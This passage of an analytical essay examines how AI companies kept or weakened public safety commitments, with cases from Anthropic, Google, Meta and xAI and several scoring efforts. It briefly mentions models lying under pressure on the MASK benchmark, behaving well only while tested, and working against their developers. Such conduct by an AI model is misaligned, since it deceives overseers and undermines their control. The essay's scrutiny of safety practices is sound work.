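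Anthropic has the better case on the text, because its promise had a stated escape clause and was therefore weaker than a promise without one. But the company publicised the promise more than the escape clause, so employees or officials who relied on the public description have a reasonable complaint. The new conditions resemble the conditional promises that Stein-Perlman recommended in 2024. If Anthropic had included them in the first version, it would have received less praise in 2023 but had much less to explain in 2026.

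Two other early revisions were smaller than the 2026 change but are harder to defend. In the first version, Anthropic promised to define its tests for ASL-4, the fourth safety level, before training models that required ASL-3. It dropped this promise in October 2024 without listing the change, and acknowledged doing so only in the March 2025 change log. Then, on 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft of its models by sophisticated insiders. About a week later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated ASL-3 safeguards.

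Anthropic justified the second change by arguing that a biological catastrophe would probably require many people to get access to an unguarded model, and that this is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft. That may well be right. But Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who has collaborated with Anthropic, thought the change might significantly reduce the required level of security. Anthropic also made the change just before the requirement would have applied.

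Anthropic has kept revising the policy. The change log in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions between April and July. Other companies have retreated too. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful. That lends some support to Anthropic's fear of being left to pause alone. It also means that Anthropic's original hope of starting a "race to the top" by example has at least partly failed.

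### Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In July 2023 Google and six other companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to publish a report on every significant new model they released to the public, covering its safety tests, its important limitations and the results of attempts to make it misbehave. The promise applied to models more powerful than those already available.

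Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, in late March 2025 but published no such report with it. A short model card followed about three weeks later, and a fuller technical report in June. Google said that the March release was experimental, that it had intended to publish the card when the model became generally available, and that it had already carried out safety tests.

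The White House text contains no deadline, so a late report doesn't clearly break the promise. Calling the model "experimental" is a weaker excuse, because the commitment covers public releases and the public could already use the model. If that label exempted a model, a company could give millions of people access for months before it had to publish a report. Readers also need the information most at release, when they are deciding whether to rely on the model and outside researchers can still warn about missing tests.

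OpenAI also released a model without a system card that spring, GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. Google did eventually publish, so its failure was being late, which is fairly mild compared with the other cases.

### Meta's leaderboard entry

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised that one of them, Maverick, ranked second on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta released a different version for download from the one it had submitted to LMArena. It disclosed in the small print of its announcement that the submitted version was experimental and tuned for conversation.

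LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model built to appeal to human voters. It later ranked the downloadable version of Maverick 32nd. Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants. One of its vice-presidents denied a separate rumour that the company had trained its models on benchmark questions.

Meta broke no public commitment, and the small print made its claim literally true. The claim was still misleading, because people who read about a model's ranking on release day assume they can use the model that earned it. The drop of 30 places shows how much the difference between the two models mattered. The episode wasn't dangerous in itself, since the leaderboard measures which answers people like. It is indirectly relevant to safety, because outsiders would find the same substitution in a safety report harder to detect than a poor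 ranking.

### xAI's late safety framework

xAI published a draft safety framework on 10 February 2025 and wrote, "We plan to release an updated version of this policy within three months". The three months ended in May without one. In July, xAI released Grok 4, which Stein-Perlman thought was plausibly the most capable model available. He complained on LessWrong that xAI had not tested it for dangerous capabilities, that the draft had unusually little detail, and that the promised update was by then more than two months late.

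Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible" and objected that xAI had published no system card for Grok 4. OpenAI competes with xAI and had its own gaps in reporting, but anyone could check whether xAI had published a card.

xAI published the finished framework in August, about three months late. In a post that Reletter lists as *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, Stein-Perlman criticised its substance. One of his objections was to xAI's test for whether a model was safe to release as far as its own intentions were concerned. The model had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK, which measures whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. He argued that this had almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk. A model could pass while lying in four cases out of ten, and one that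 behaved well during the test could still cause harm later. Stein-Perlman said that xAI had not replied and that he had heard no disagreement.

The missed deadline is easy to prove because both dates are public. xAI could answer that "we plan to" is not a promise, but it gave a specific period for a specific document, then released a major model after that period expired.

It is less clear how much the delay mattered to safety. One reader replied to Stein-Perlman that other companies' frameworks seemed largely fake and powerless, and that looking at what xAI was asking of regulators would be more useful. If the reader is right, xAI's failure to publish a framework on time is weak evidence of how dangerous its models were, though it would still be evidence of whether others can rely on the company's stated plans.

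## What can a reader infer from the list, and how have others responded?

A reader commenting on AI Lab Watch's July 2024 announcement wanted to know how much to infer from the short Google DeepMind section. DeepMind might have behaved better than its rivals, Stein-Perlman might have heard more gossip about companies in the San Francisco Bay Area (DeepMind's headquarters are in London), or he might not have looked very hard for incidents involving DeepMind.

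He told the reader to "read a bit into it" and named two biases. His Bay Area circle was familiar with Anthropic, and OpenAI and Anthropic made commitments and spoke publicly about safety more than other companies did. He thought the second was good, but it also gave them more opportunities to slip up. By contrast, he said xAI had a clean record because it never talked about safety, and he warned the reader not to infer that it was "virtuous or trustworthy". A year later, when he criticised xAI over the release of Grok 4, he explained that he wrote very little about xAI and Meta because they did so little on safety, which he counted against them.

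Contacts in London would partly correct the geographical bias. More research would not correct the other bias and could make it worse, because a diligent researcher would probably find the most new cases at the companies that had promised the most.

A lack of incidents is informative only if an incident would probably have been discovered. By July 2024 Google had signed the White House commitments and published a safety framework. Critics therefore had promises to check, so DeepMind's short section is mild evidence in its favour. xAI had promised little beyond an international pledge it signed that May, so its clean record was almost no evidence in its favour.

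### What a fair comparison would need

The table shows how four hypothetical companies would appear on a list of broken promises.

| Hypothetical company | Promises made | Promises broken | Breaches that critics notice | Entries on the list | Share of promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 3 | All | 3 | 10% |
| B | 2 | 1 | All | 1 | 50% |
| C | 30 | 6 | One in three | 2 | 20% |
| D | 0 | 0 | None to notice | 0 | Undefined |

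Company D has no entries because it never promised anything. Of the other three, A has the most entries but the best record of keeping its promises. B broke half its promises but has only one entry. C broke twice as many promises as A but has fewer entries, perhaps because its former staff don't talk to journalists.

To rank these companies fairly, someone would need a full list of what each had promised, including the promises it kept, and would have to investigate every company equally hard. They would also have to weight the promises. Suppose 29 of A's promises are routine and count for one point each, while its promise to pause development if a model becomes too dangerous counts for 21, making 50 points in total. If A breaks three routine promises, it has broken 3/50, or 6%, of its promises by weight. If it breaks the promise to pause and two routine ones, it has broken 23/50, or 46%.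 Either way, A has three entries on the list. But someone has to choose the weights, and A's critics would probably give the promise to pause more weight than A would.

This method works only for promises. Nobody can count the times a company could have misled people but didn't, so there is no comparable percentage for incidents like Meta's leaderboard entry or OpenAI's exit agreements.

### Scores on the White House commitments

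Researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford have made part of this comparison. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed the White House's eight voluntary commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions based on the original wording, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point for each yes supported by documents it had published by the end of 2024.

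Two of the researchers independently answered all 30 questions for each company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest at 13%. The table gives the results for four companies.

| Commitment | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Average of all 16 |
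|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (trying to make models misbehave) | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% | 35% |
| Sharing information on risks with governments and other companies | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% | 23% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
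| Public reporting on models | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% | 55% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% | 35% |
| All 30 questions | 83% | 80% | 77% | 67% | 53% |

Unlike a compiler of incidents, Wang and colleagues gave credit for kept promises and searched for the same things at every company. They also picked up omissions that would never make the news, such as the many companies that had published nothing to show how they protected their model weights. (The 23% average for that commitment includes full marks for Palantir. In their summary the researchers count Palantir as zero, which brings the average down to 17%.)

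The questions all count equally, regardless of importance, which affects the order at the top. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 and Anthropic 24. Without the three questions about society's greatest challenges, on topics like climate research and worker training, Anthropic would lead 24 to 23 out of 27.

A company can score low without having broken its word. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence of what they had done, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. High scores can also be misleading. Many companies got full scores for marking AI-generated audio and images because they made no models that produce either. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

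Wang and colleagues also excluded leaks and press reports, which supplied much of the evidence in OpenAI's disputes over computing power and exit agreements. A company that published an excellent policy and secretly ignored it would score well. Publishing a lot raises a company's score in this study but also gives critics more material for a list of incidents, so OpenAI's first place is compatible with a long list.

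The researchers recommend that companies report publicly on each commitment, perhaps six months after making it. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its commitments alongside its actions, but don't treat the page as proof that Anthropic kept them. If every company published such a page, critics would at least know how many commitments there were to check.

### Whether broken promises are the right thing to track

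Stein-Perlman himself had doubts about tracking promises. In a later forum discussion, a reader suggested that a watchdog should run a "wall of shame" to deter companies from backing out of safety commitments. Stein-Perlman replied that this would discourage companies from making specific commitments that others could check. He added that a company that makes several real commitments and breaks some tends to be better than one that makes none.

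The reader proposed a table with one colour for companies that had not promised a measure, another for those that had promised it and a third for those doing it. Under this scheme, a promise would count as better than no promise. Stein-Perlman agreed that this was progress, but thought nearly all commitments were too weak or vague for it to help much. He was less worried about clear violations than about companies that could comply with a vague policy while being unsafe, and he called tracking compliance "overrated" compared with asking how well prepared a company is.

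Some evidence suggests that strict promises have side effects. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, has said it created "enormous" pressure to declare that the company's models lacked dangerous capabilities. Admitting to them could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors continued. Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result. Still, if critics punish broken promises severely, a company may find it easier to distort its test results, which is harder for outsiders to detect, than to break a promise openly.

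Critics can reduce the problem by treating an admitted failure more leniently than a hidden one. Stein-Perlman did this in summer 2024 over OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI had said in its Preparedness Framework that it would publish the model's risk level in each category, but at first it published only an overall rating of medium. Stein-Perlman complained that OpenAI was taking credit for following its framework while ignoring the missing ratings. He said it would probably have been fine if the company had admitted it was behind schedule and explained its plan. When OpenAI published a system card with most of the missing information five days later, he added a note praising it. A list that records a complaint should also record the correction, because otherwise companies will have less reason to correct their failures.

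Another objection is that the promises have little to do with safety. The reader who dismissed companies' frameworks as largely fake in the 2025 discussion of xAI believed that nothing an AI company was likely to do would make it safe to build systems much smarter than humans. On that view, the main thing that matters about a company is whether it supports regulation and speaks openly about the danger. Stein-Perlman thought that companies' own preparations could make a difference, and that even weak frameworks were informative, because a company that calls a model safe on the basis of terrible tests, or has no plan for a model that works against its developers, will probably handle a more dangerous model badly too.

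The reader did agree that companies should keep their commitments even when the content isn't very important, and thought xAI had "messed up pretty badly" by missing its own deadline. The objection therefore does little to weaken the list as evidence of whether a company keeps its word.

Gallagher describes a case in which tracking compliance could miss the problem. Just before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law. Gallagher says it defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. An auditor who checked Anthropic against the framework would probably find that it had complied. If Gallagher is right about the document, Anthropic could weaken its safeguards considerably without committing a violation that anyone could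 list. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which campaigns on these issues, and a company might reasonably be careful about what it makes legally binding.

### Attention from companies and researchers

No company appears to have replied publicly to the list as a whole. Companies answered particular accusations, usually after journalists, senators or former employees made them. The list also drew little attention from readers. On LessWrong, the post announcing it received 91 points and three comments, compared with 225 points and 30 comments for the post launching the site.

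Researchers have used the rest of AI Lab Watch more than its integrity page. Wang and colleagues include the site among earlier efforts to score AI companies. The Future of Life Institute names the site as an inspiration for its own ratings and uses the site's record of the companies' safety research. Clear citations of the integrity page are hard to find, so there is little sign that it changed how any company behaved.

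### Other records of company conduct

Several organisations have since produced records that overlap with Stein-Perlman's. The closest in form is *Artificial Guarantees*, which the campaign group ControlAI lists under January 2025 on its *Projects* page. *Artificial Guarantees* pairs what companies and their leaders have said with what they later said or did. For example, it contrasts Altman's warning that AI could mean "lights out for all of us" with his later prediction that human-level AI would change the world less than people think.

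The format is easy to read but leaves out a lot, including the companies' replies. Altman may have changed his mind, and a forecast isn't a promise. ControlAI also contrasts Anthropic's support for government testing of AI with its lobbying on a California proposal, but a company can favour regulation and still object to a particular version of it. ControlAI also treats it as established that Anthropic promised not to advance the frontier, though the written evidence for such a promise is weak.

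The OpenAI Files, from June 2025, is a much longer record of a single company. *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) describes how two nonprofit watchdogs, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, compiled it from legal complaints, press reports, open letters and social media posts. Much of it concerns Altman's leadership, and it also proposes reforms. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment. Most of the material was already public, so readers shouldn't count the Files as independent confirmation of the original reports. It also covers only OpenAI, so it can't show whether rival companies behave any better.

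The Midas Project (2025) covered more companies in a separate report in February 2025, on the 16 that had promised at a summit in Seoul to adopt policies for evaluating severe risks. It found that most had fallen short. Because the companies had all made the same promise with a deadline, the report could identify those that had done nothing, which a list of incidents tends to miss. The report also graded the companies' policies, but its author told forum readers not to take the grades too seriously because they were one opinionated view.

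The group also runs Watchtower, a site that tracks changes to companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them, including the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Gallagher describes two other cases:

- A week after xAI published its August 2025 framework, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9% on the MASK honesty test against the framework's limit of 50%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objects that the danger of losing control is arguably greater for models that act on their own, as coding models often do.
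- In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. Its score on a difficult reasoning test was 84.6%, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework requires new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

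The case against xAI is stronger than the case against Google, because the limit and the score are both numbers and xAI's defence relies on an exception made for its own model. The case against Google depends on an inference about which model the company was running. Even so, the list's short section on DeepMind in 2024 is not a reliable guide to the company's record in 2026.

The broadest of these efforts is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which comes out about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protections for whistleblowers. They also sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and xAI got an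 F.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened commitments, including pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds. The institute also criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which it thought undermined an otherwise reasonable whistleblowing policy. Anthropic could rank first despite weakening its pledge because the experts graded each company's safety practices as a whole.

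The institute is an advocate as well as a publisher of ratings. Axios reported that its chair, Max Tegmark, said with the July release that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". Outside experts do the grading and can weigh the evidence within each area as they see fit, so two of them may grade the same company differently for reasons that readers can't see. The institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. If a company has misled people in those reports, its grade may be too high.
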